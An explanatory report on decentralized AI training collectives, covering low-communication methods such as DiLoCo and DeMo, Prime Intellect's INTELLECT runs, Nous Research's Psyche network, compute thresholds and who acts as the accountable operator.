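# Open decentralized training collectives: their scale, who answers for them, and compute thresholds

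## What a decentralized training collective is

A decentralized training collective is a group of separate parties who pool hardware over the internet to train one AI model. The members may be firms with spare servers, universities, or individuals with gaming computers. They mostly contribute time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic in machine learning. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research organize many of these efforts, and some others run on blockchain networks that pay contributors in tokens. Collectives usually train a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

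Most large models are instead trained in data centers, where one company controls thousands of closely connected chips. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on this arrangement continuing, because governments can easily keep track of a few very large sites. A collective has no such site and may also lack an obvious owner, so it may be unclear whom a regulator or court would turn to if a training run went wrong.

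In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say the decentralized training movement aims to widen access to AI and provide a counterweight to the largest cloud companies. They estimate that the most prominent startups in the field had raised around $145 million in venture capital by 2025.

### Company clusters and volunteer science

A company that trains one model across several of its own data centers uses much of the same technology as a collective. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Kryś and colleagues call this kind of single-company training "distributed". They reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the compute and no central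 entity coordinates the work.

The condition about coordination is hard to apply. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote, yet they class INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect organized, as decentralized. If the definition required that there be no coordinator, it might well exclude every run. Separate ownership of the hardware is a safer test because it doesn't depend on how much control a central party keeps.

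Volunteer science projects pass that test on hardware, but they do a different kind of work. Folding@home, one of the best known, simulates the motion of proteins. Research labs design the simulations, volunteers run them on spare computer time, and Greg Bowman, whose lab is at the University of Pennsylvania, leads the project. Folding@home's *Who “owns” the results?* explains that its scientists submit their analyses to journals and then give other researchers the raw data on request. Each volunteer's computer can finish its piece of a simulation without exchanging data with the others. Computers training a single model can't work this independently, because each one's work changes the numbers that all the others need.

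*Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to bring volunteers to that harder task. The organizers recruited 40 people, most of them Bengali speakers, to train a small language model for Bengali. The volunteers connected 91 devices, the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs, and the model was ready after eight days. The project was a collective by the definition above, but its organizers were publicly identifiable and admitted participants through a list of approved users.

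### The six functions of an operator

An accountable operator is a person or body that controls a training run and has to answer for it. In an ordinary project, the operator performs six functions. The table shows who performs them in the two related kinds of project.

| Function | What it involves | A company using its own data centers | Folding@home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Choosing the model design, data and code, and launching | The company | The research labs |
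| Admitting contributors | Deciding whose machines may join | The company, which admits no outsiders | The project, which offers its software to anyone |
| Supplying compute | Providing and running the machines | The company | Volunteers |
| Paying for it | Covering hardware and electricity | The company | Volunteers, for their own machines |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Keeping the trained model and deciding on its release | The company | No weights; the project keeps and shares simulation data |
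| Stopping the run | Ending the work, for any reason | The company | The labs and the project, by sending out no more work |

A collective can spread some of these functions widely and leave others with one party. By definition, every collective spreads the supply of compute, so a long list of contributors reveals little about who controls it. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) formalizes a similar point by scoring data ownership, training authority and the authority to combine participants' updates separately. In one example, three machines combine the updates. If a single party has authority over all three, the system scores zero for authority to combine updates, just as it would with one machine, even though the network diagram still shows three.

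Admission shows why the functions need to be treated separately. Some runs are whitelisted, or open only to approved participants, while others are permissionless, or open to anyone who meets the technical requirements. *Covenant-72B* (2026), the technical report on a 72-billion-parameter run, says earlier efforts fell short of fully open participation because they relied on whitelisted contributors. But a permissionless run may still have a gatekeeper. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents Pluralis Research's training system as one that no single entity owns or orchestrates. It also describes a single component, the Authorizer, that admits machines to an ongoing run. This report compares all the cases below on the same six functions.

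### Counting training compute

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. (FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s, is a measure of speed.) A simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the figure Epoch AI gives for INTELLECT-1. The formula also fits an example in the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports as a model with 3.8 billion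 parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or treaty attaches duties to a model or its developer. The lowest of the main thresholds is 10^23 FLOP, which indicates a general-purpose model according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

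### Why ordinary training fails over home internet

At each training step, a machine runs the model on a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter showing which way and how strongly to adjust it. When many machines share the work, they most commonly use data parallelism, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data. All the machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

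The computers have to exchange updates at every training step, and each update is as large as the model. Data centers can do this because their internal links carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second. Epoch AI estimates that a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower.

Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, sending one full gradient and receiving the average back would mean transferring about 43 trillion bits, which would take eight days on a 60-megabit-per-second connection. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or roughly 235,000 updates. At eight days per update, the run would last about 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, participants willing to wait ten minutes for each exchange could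 train a model with at most around 600 million parameters.

Unreliable machines make matters worse. In a synchronous run, no machine can start the next step until every machine has finished the current one. Standard training software also fixes the list of machines at the start, so when one disappears during an exchange, the others wait for a while and then the whole job aborts. Data centers have this problem too. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. But a data center has spare machines, and its operator can restart from the last saved copy. Restarting helps little when participants leave every few minutes.

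### DiLoCo, step by step

The way around the bandwidth problem is to communicate less. Low-communication training covers methods that let machines train separately for many steps and exchange small, compressed updates. Much of the current work builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each participant in a run, with its own machine or group of GPUs, is a peer. One round goes like this:

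1. All peers start from the same shared copy of the model.
2. Each peer trains its copy alone, on its own portion of the data, for a set number of inner steps. This is usually in the hundreds, and the peers exchange nothing in the meantime.
3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient, a record of the net change from all that separate training.
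4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients.
5. In the outer step, a second optimization procedure applies the average to the shared copy. Every peer takes over the updated copy, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter is 1.00 in the shared copy, and three peers train separately and end up at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06. If the outer step applies 70% of the average, the shared value becomes 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.958. In practice the outer step also has momentum, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the current one. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer procedures, and a version with momentum worked best.

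A pseudo-gradient is so called because it is only the difference between two sets of parameters, whereas an ordinary gradient is derived mathematically from the model's error. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, acknowledge that treating a pseudo-gradient as a gradient lacks a complete theoretical basis. The case for DiLoCo is therefore mainly experimental.

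Peers can spend more of their time training if they synchronize less often. Kryś and colleagues imagine a peer that needs 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to synchronize over the internet. If it synchronizes after every batch, it spends 6.25% of its time training and the rest waiting. Synchronizing after every 500 batches instead raises the training share above 97%.

The original experiments on model quality were encouraging but small. Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers that synchronized every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of compute and 500 times the communication. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, their largest model had 400 million parameters,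 and most of their runs began from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps.

Prime Intellect then tested the method over the internet. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on machines in Canada, Finland and two American states. The four workers computed separately for about 67.5 minutes at a time and then spent about 5 minutes averaging, so communication took up 6.9% of the total time. The quality results were more mixed than DeepMind's. With 500 steps between exchanges, perplexity at this size was 11.14, compared with 10.52 for conventional training. Exchanging every 125 steps lowered it to 10.76. Each worker consisted of eight H100s, which are expensive data-center GPUs, so these were not hobbyist machines. The connections between them ran at 127 to 935 megabits per second.

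### Compression and error feedback

Participants can also make their messages shorter, as well as sending them less often. Quantization means using fewer bits for each number. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and going to 4 cuts it to an eighth. Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection. The two techniques combine well, and SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B, adds both to DiLoCo.

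Both techniques discard information, and small changes that a peer drops round after round could add up to something the model never learns. The standard remedy is error feedback. A peer records the difference between what it computed and what it sent, then adds that difference to its next message, so small changes arrive late instead of being lost. Suppose a peer can send only multiples of 0.01 and computes a change of 0.004. It sends zero and keeps the 0.004. If the next round produces another 0.004, the total is 0.008, so the peer sends 0.01 and carries −0.002 into the following round.

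In the original DiLoCo, the peers wait while the whole model crosses the network at once. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into blocks of layers, synchronized one block at a time, and let the peers keep training while the data traveled. Combined with 4-bit numbers, this cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism, at similar quality. In their simulations, peers training a 100-billion-parameter model could spend 95% of their time computing on a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas ordinary data parallelism would need 300. Even 1 gigabit per second is about 17 times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

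### Splitting the model, and reinforcement learning

Memory also limits data parallelism, because every peer must hold the complete model and the working data of the training procedure. Douillard and colleagues put the total at more than 1,100 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, many times what a home graphics card can store.

Model parallelism avoids this by dividing the model. In its pipeline form, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives gradients back along the same route. Even modest GPUs can then help train a model that none of them could hold alone. This also affects who holds the weights, since a participant with one slice does not have a usable model. The drawback is that intermediate results cross the network for every small batch, and Avraham and colleagues had to compress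 them about a hundredfold to make the method workable over the internet. The problem is smaller for larger models. Epoch AI explains that as layers get wider, communication grows in proportion to the width while computation grows with its square, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines than either form of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. In pretraining, every prediction feeds into an update that the machines have to share. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterward, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better kind of attempt more likely. Writing the attempts takes most of the computation, and Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of prediction passes to update passes as high as 1,000 to 1.

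A machine that only writes attempts at tasks computes no gradients, so it needs less memory. It sends back some text and a score instead of the billions of numbers a pretraining peer would send. It needs fresh copies of the model from time to time, but in asynchronous reinforcement learning it can keep working with a version that is a few updates old (often two to five, according to Epoch AI) while the new one downloads. A smaller group of well-connected machines can compute the updates. A run can therefore have very many compute contributors while whoever runs the training machines still controls the weights.

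### What it costs in efficiency

Low-communication training saves bandwidth partly by using more compute. Models trained on separate peers diverge, and averaging them does not recover everything they learned. The loss grows with the number of peers. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and that a run with 10,000 nodes might need about 6 times as many FLOP as a centralized run of the same quality. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of how efficiently a developer uses them, so a collective with this loss would reach a given threshold with a weaker model than a data center would.

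Epoch AI calls the larger figure naive. It assumes that each eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. The underlying data come from Charles and colleagues, who also found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight copies training in parallel, the model's prediction error was 3.9% higher than under ordinary data parallelism at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. By their fitted curve, closing the 1.1% gap would take roughly a quarter more compute, which is less than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5. At 10 billion parameters, two copies slightly outperformed conventional training and four did slightly worse. These results suggest that training a large model across a few well-equipped peers loses very little. They offer much less guidance on a run with 10,000 nodes, which is more than a thousand times the eight copies that Charles and colleagues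 tested at most.

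## Prime Intellect's INTELLECT runs

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023 by Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, has released three generations of language models under the name INTELLECT. Outside contributors supplied most of the computing for the first two, while the company trained the third on a single cluster that it ran itself. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, reported the company's seed round in April 2024. The OpenDiLoCo experiment followed in July, and in October the company began training a model with nine times as many parameters.

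### INTELLECT-1: pretraining on three continents

INTELLECT-1 was a pretraining run in which every contributor's machine helped compute the updates. The model has 10 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), training on 1 trillion tokens took 42 days and ended on November 22, 2024. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 60% of the lowest of the main compute thresholds.

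Thirty providers lent machines in five countries. The run started with four nodes and used up to 14 at once. Each node had eight H100s, so the maximum was 112 GPUs, in up to eight data centers. The contributors included Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Arcee AI, a startup that also worked on the model after pretraining. The acknowledgments list many of the others only by an online handle. These individuals also had access to data-center hardware, since they contributed H100 nodes.

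The peers used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps per round, which took 38 minutes. They then exchanged pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number instead of 32. Synchronizing a hundredth as often and sending a quarter of the data each time cut traffic by a factor of 400 compared with ordinary data parallelism. The time that synchronizing took depended heavily on distance:

| Location of the machines | Median time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing | Share of peak chip speed used |
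|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no communication | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

With machines on three continents, 38 minutes of computing alternated with nearly 8 minutes of synchronizing, which gives the 83% in the table. (Elsewhere Jaghouar and colleagues put communication at 2–10% of total training time, which doesn't fit their own global figure.)

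The last column is model FLOPS utilization, the useful arithmetic the chips did as a share of the most they could do. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, gives 38–43% for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. A chip in INTELLECT-1 was therefore nearly as productive as one of Meta's, although synchronizing 16,000 chips is much harder than synchronizing 112. Utilization also doesn't account for the learning lost when peers train separately.

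Machines joined and left throughout the run. Each one sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any machine that sent none for six seconds. A new machine joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model from one of them. Once, 4 of 12 machines disappeared together, and the organizers chose to go back to a saved copy. They also didn't know in advance how much computing people would donate, so they liked a training schedule that holds the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for most of the run. This let them decide later how many tokens to train on.

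All the machines were on one virtual private network because the communication software could only reach private addresses. Contributors therefore needed access to that network, which fits the Covenant-72B report's description of earlier runs as whitelisted. The restriction probably mattered for safety too. Jaghouar and colleagues describe several ways to detect a dead machine but none to detect one that sent false pseudo-gradients, which could have damaged the shared model.

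The finished model was respectable for its size but well behind the best models of its time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5%. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and the smaller LLaMA scored 78.2%. Jaghouar and colleagues considered their results strong evidence that DiLoCo works at 10 billion parameters. The method did produce a working model, but they didn't train a second copy conventionally, and the models they compared it with had different training data, so it's hard to say how much the method reduced quality.

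### INTELLECT-2: strangers write, a trusted cluster trains

For its next run, in spring 2025, Prime Intellect switched to reinforcement learning and opened participation to anyone with suitable hardware. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, divided the work among three groups of machines:

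- Contributors' machines downloaded the current model and wrote reasoning traces, which are worked attempts at math and coding problems.
- Validators, which the organizers trusted, checked the traces.
- A trusted cluster used the accepted traces to update the model and sent out the new weights.

At each step, contributors' machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 attempts in total. A program scored each attempt 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. If all 16 attempts at a problem got the same score, the model could not learn from comparing them, so the system discarded them and requested more. This filtering increased the share of the work that outside contributors could do. Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so contributors' machines did roughly four-fifths of the total.

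After each update, a network of relay servers delivered the new weights, a 62-gigabyte file. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, and contributors meanwhile kept generating traces with an older version. The organizers had tested such delays beforehand on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even when the traces came from a version four steps old, the model learned as well as it did with no delay.

The system was still partly centralized. Contributors installed software that reported their hardware to a discovery service, then waited for a signed invitation from a program called the orchestrator, which assigned tasks, collected logs and could restart the work on any node. A blockchain ledger recorded each contributor's work and who owned the run. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator and the discovery service were centralized, and say they planned to replace both with a peer-to-peer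 design.

### How Prime Intellect checked untrusted work

An anonymous contributor who expects a reward has reasons to cheat. Running a smaller model would be cheaper, and so would cutting answers short or choosing only easy problems. Prime Intellect's main defense was a method called TOPLOC, which produces a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations:

1. While a contributor's machine writes a trace, its software records a fingerprint of the model's final internal state after every 32 tokens. This slows the writing by about 1%.
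2. The machine uploads the trace and the fingerprints together.
3. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and recalculates the same internal states.
4. The validator compares the two. Honest results differ slightly from one type of GPU to another, so TOPLOC tolerates small differences, but it reliably detects an altered model or one running at lower precision.

A validator can check a trace up to 100 times as fast as the machine that wrote it, because a model has to write one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. It can also check only a random sample, since contributors don't know which traces it will pick. During the run, checking typically took less than a minute.

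TOPLOC alone wouldn't catch a contributor who wrote the text with a small model and then used the large one only to make the fingerprints. The validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. When a model samples its own text, most of the chosen tokens have a probability near 1. Text from a different model also has a second group of tokens near 0. To detect answers that stopped too early, the validators required the end marker to have a probability above 10%, unless the answer had reached the maximum length.

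The organizers also took away the choice of problems. Each machine drew its problems at random from a starting number, or seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions so far in that step

A validator could repeat the calculation to check whether the contributor had used the right problems. The system rejected any file that failed a check, removed the sender from the pool, and "slashed" the sender, a blockchain term for taking away a deposit as a penalty.

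The scores were less well protected. Contributors' machines ran the programs that scored the answers, and validators checked that the reported scores fell within set bounds. A wrong answer falsely scored as 1 would pass that check, and Jaghouar and colleagues don't list re-scoring the answers among the validators' checks. The method also works only on generated text. Validators can't use it to check a pseudo-gradient, so it would not have made INTELLECT-1 safe to open to strangers.

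### Small gains, and a second product from the same network

INTELLECT-2 was more successful as a demonstration of the system than as a better model. These are its scores beside those of the model it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
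| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain of 2.2 points on the 2024 exam is less than one extra correct answer. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Their test with delayed traces partly supports this explanation, because the delay itself did no harm, but they ran it only on a much smaller model. The organizers also wanted to let users set how long the model reasons, but the model did not learn to keep to the limits in the two weeks available.

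The same kind of network can also produce training data. Prime Intellect published two million reasoning traces as SYNTHETIC-1 in February 2025. In July it released SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million traces that it described as collaboratively generated. Contributors to such a dataset have no updates to exchange because they aren't training a model. Anyone can use the traces later, as Prime Intellect did within months.

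### INTELLECT-3: a single cluster

INTELLECT-3, which the company released in November 2025, is not the work of a collective. It has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and did all the further training on one cluster of 512 H200s over two months (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The cluster's internal network ran at 400 gigabits per second, nearly 700 times the average speed at which INTELLECT-2's weights had traveled.

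The two months included trial runs as well as the final training. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The first stage covered about 217 billion tokens. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so this stage took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a quarter of the compute for INTELLECT-1. Reinforcement learning followed on 60 of the 64 nodes, of which 44 generated attempts and 16 trained the model. Over the two months, the cluster had at least six times as many GPU-days available as INTELLECT-1 would have had if all 112 of its GPUs had been present from the first day.

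This time the improvement was clear. INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished model from the same base, on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues reported. The shared base makes this a fairer comparison than those available for INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 against 82.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench, but led by only about one point on GPQA-Diamond.

Outsiders contributed indirectly, though none of their machines took part in the run. The programming problems drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, and the company used training tasks from the Environments Hub, a public library that anyone can add to.

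### Why the company may have left the collective model

Prime Intellect's model announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, gives no reason for using one cluster. It credits INTELLECT-2 for the asynchronous approach, which INTELLECT-3 also used. The run still used separate GPUs for generating attempts and for training, and Senghaas and colleagues say the part that generates attempts could run across several clusters.

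Slow connections would have hindered INTELLECT-3's training but probably not prevented it. At 16 bits per number, a copy of the model takes up about 212 gigabytes, which would take about 48 minutes to send at the speed of INTELLECT-2's deliveries. That delay is nearly two training steps of 25 minutes each, and INTELLECT-3's training allowed for attempts up to eight steps out of date.

Memory and security look like more serious obstacles. A contributor would need several data-center GPUs to hold a model of this size, which would exclude many people who could join a less demanding run. In INTELLECT-2, the model wrote short programs that contributors' machines could run with simple safeguards, but Jaghouar and colleagues warned that more complex tasks would require stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 learned to repair real software projects, taking up to 200 turns per task, in isolated environments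 that Prime Intellect hosted. At times, more than 4,000 of these environments ran at once for the programming problems alone.

Prime Intellect also had a commercial reason to use GPUs in one place. It presented INTELLECT-3 as an example of what customers could do with the tools on its platform, and customers who want to train a model on private data are unlikely to want strangers' machines involved. The company's choice is therefore weak evidence that decentralized training had reached a technical limit. It is better evidence that Prime Intellect found 512 GPUs in one place more convenient than a larger volunteer network, once it could get them. INTELLECT-3's stronger results don't settle whether there was a technical limit either, because its starting model, data and amount of compute all differed from INTELLECT-2's.

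### The company in 2026

Prime Intellect raised most of its money after its decentralized runs. A $130 million round in July 2026 brought its total funding to just over $150 million. The investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel took part. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes the business as a cloud platform for customizing existing open models. A short Axios notice (2026) called the company an "agentic AI building platform" and didn't mention decentralized training.

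According to Sacra's market-research profile *Prime Intellect*, the company makes money by renting out GPUs, managing customers' training runs, running finished models and providing isolated environments for code. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reported that the company says it has more than $100 million in annual revenue and over 6,000 customers.

Prime Intellect has continued the model series with INTELLECT-3.1, which its public download page, *INTELLECT-3.1*, describes as INTELLECT-3 with more reinforcement learning on math, coding and agent tasks. The company did not return to volunteers' hardware for this model. None of the titles of its posts between SYNTHETIC-2 and early June 2026 mentions a new decentralized run. By October the company was promoting Prime Agent, a coding assistant. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime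 Agent in Rust*, describe how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the product in two weeks. The agents ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rather than on an INTELLECT model.

Prime Intellect may still use some of its earlier technology to obtain hardware. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says the company can gather idle capacity from data centers around the world and run reinforcement learning across it. If so, a customer's model might train on machines with many owners. But those owners would be paid suppliers, and the customer would know which company to hold to its contract.

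### The six functions in the INTELLECT runs

The table compares who performed each function. Where the technical reports leave the division of costs open, it gives the likeliest reading.

| Function | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, from Alibaba's model | Prime Intellect, from Z.ai's model |
| Admitting contributors | Prime Intellect, through a private network | Open to anyone with suitable hardware, by invitation from the company's orchestrator | No outside machines |
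| Supplying compute | 30 outside providers | Outsiders for writing traces, a trusted cluster for training | One cluster under the company's control |
| Paying for it | Mostly the providers, as donors | Probably outsiders for their own machines and the company for the rest | Prime Intellect |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Every node held a copy; the company published | Contributors received copies; the company published | Prime Intellect |
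| Stopping the run | Prime Intellect, though peers held all they needed to continue | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |

The accountable operator is easy to identify in all three runs. A registered American company chose the model and the data, wrote most of the software and published the result under its own name. The INTELLECT-3 report gives the company's legal name, Prime Intellect, Inc., and an address for correspondence. INTELLECT-2 let strangers supply compute, but the company kept almost all control over the run.

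The contributors' position is less clear. Jaghouar and colleagues explain how the system punished bad work, but they give no legal terms on who would be responsible if the model caused harm. Any such terms would mainly settle matters between the company and its contributors, and an injured outsider would not be a party to them. Contributors could reasonably argue that they were only suppliers. In INTELLECT-2 they ran software the company provided, on problems they couldn't choose, and had no say over what the cluster did with the results. They could also be hard to find. The report's acknowledgments list 18 contributors, most of them by handle, and eight of those names also appear in the acknowledgments for INTELLECT-1.

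INTELLECT-1's contributors, who had less oversight from validators, also had more power over the model because each node held a full copy of it and the optimizer state, which a run needs to resume where it left off. Prime Intellect also released the training software for anyone to use. If the company had ended the run halfway through, a group of contributors with enough GPUs could have set up their own network and continued training.

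## Nous Research's Psyche network

Prime Intellect coordinated INTELLECT-2 through a program that it controlled. Nous Research, a startup formed in 2023, has moved much of that job to Solana, a public blockchain. It announced its Psyche network on January 27, 2025, according to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and carries out its rules automatically, coordinates each run. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its runs have "no human intermediary". That is a fair description of the routine work, but people still chose the models, approved the machines, and ended the network's largest run long before it had covered the planned data.

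### How a run works

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* divides the network into three parts. The coordinator is the smart contract. It stores the state of the run, the list of participants and a link to the latest saved copy of the model, and it supplies the random numbers that determine each participant's task. It doesn't train the model or store the model itself. Clients are the machines with GPUs that do the training. A data provider supplies the text, either from each client's own disk or from a server.

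Nous splits a run into epochs of, for example, 500 training steps. One epoch goes like this:

1. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of clients have connected.
2. The clients download the current model from Hugging Face or from each other.
3. The coordinator provides a random seed that determines which text each client will train on.
4. Each client computes its part of the update and sends it directly to the other clients.
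5. Some clients also serve as witnesses. They record whose results arrived and send the coordinator a short summary.
6. If enough witnesses report, the next step begins. Training pauses at the end of the epoch, or earlier if too few clients or witnesses remain. Some clients then save the model, and machines can join or leave.

The witnesses' summary is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each result, a witness uses several formulas to convert it into positions in the row, then sets those bits to 1. Anyone can later check for a result by looking up its positions. If any of those bits is 0, the witness didn't record the result, and if all are 1, it almost certainly did. The filter gives occasional false positives but is much shorter than a full record.

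### DeMo and DisTrO

Unlike DiLoCo's peers, which exchange large updates at long intervals, Psyche's clients exchange updates at every step, so each message has to be very small. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying method, which Nous developed into a family of methods called DisTrO.

DeMo compresses momentum, which is a running average of recent gradients. In ordinary data parallelism, every machine has the same momentum. Under DeMo each client keeps its own and shares only the most informative parts:

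1. The client adds its latest gradient to its momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. The transform rewrites a block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns of different strengths.
3. The client picks the strongest few patterns in each block and sends their strengths and positions.
4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its own momentum. What remains provides error feedback.
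5. The clients combine all the messages, reverse the transform and update the model.

Peng and colleagues found that without the subtraction, clients kept sending the same patterns and the model learned less well. Subtracting only 20% of what a client had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

DeMo was tested on 64 H100s with models of 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows results for the larger model. The upload times assume a typical home connection of 60 megabits per second.

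| Method | Data sent per GPU at each step | Upload time at home speed | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2,417 MB | 5.4 minutes | 43% | 68% |
| DeMo, 16 patterns per block | 55 MB | 7 seconds | 47% | 70% |
| DeMo, 1 pattern per block | 3.4 MB | 0.5 seconds | 41% | 69% |

With 16 patterns, DeMo sent 44 times less data, and the model scored slightly higher on both tests of everyday reasoning. With one pattern, it sent about 700 times less data, and the model scored slightly lower on HellaSwag. But each client also has to receive every other client's messages, so its downloads grow with the number of clients.

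Psyche compresses the messages further. Nous Research found that clients could send only the sign of each pattern's strength, which takes one bit, instead of the full value. If the two strongest patterns in a block have strengths of 0.9 and −0.7, the client sends a plus, a minus and the two positions. Sending only signs cut the messages to less than a third of their previous size. The positions still take up space, which limits the reduction.

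Clients also begin the next step while the previous results are still traveling, and apply each update two steps after computing it. Nous says message size grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so it expects communication to matter less as models grow. The DeMo experiments don't show this. With eight patterns per block, message size and the number of parameters both grew by a factor of 3.7 between the smaller model and the larger one, with messages growing from 7.5 to 27.6 megabytes.

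### Why the network needs a whitelist

A witness can confirm that a result arrived, but the result might still be useless or harmful. Psyche's design calls for some clients to repeat others' work and compare the results. They can't expect an exact match, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently and these differences accumulate over billions of operations. The clients' copies of the model also differ a little, because they never exchange complete updates.

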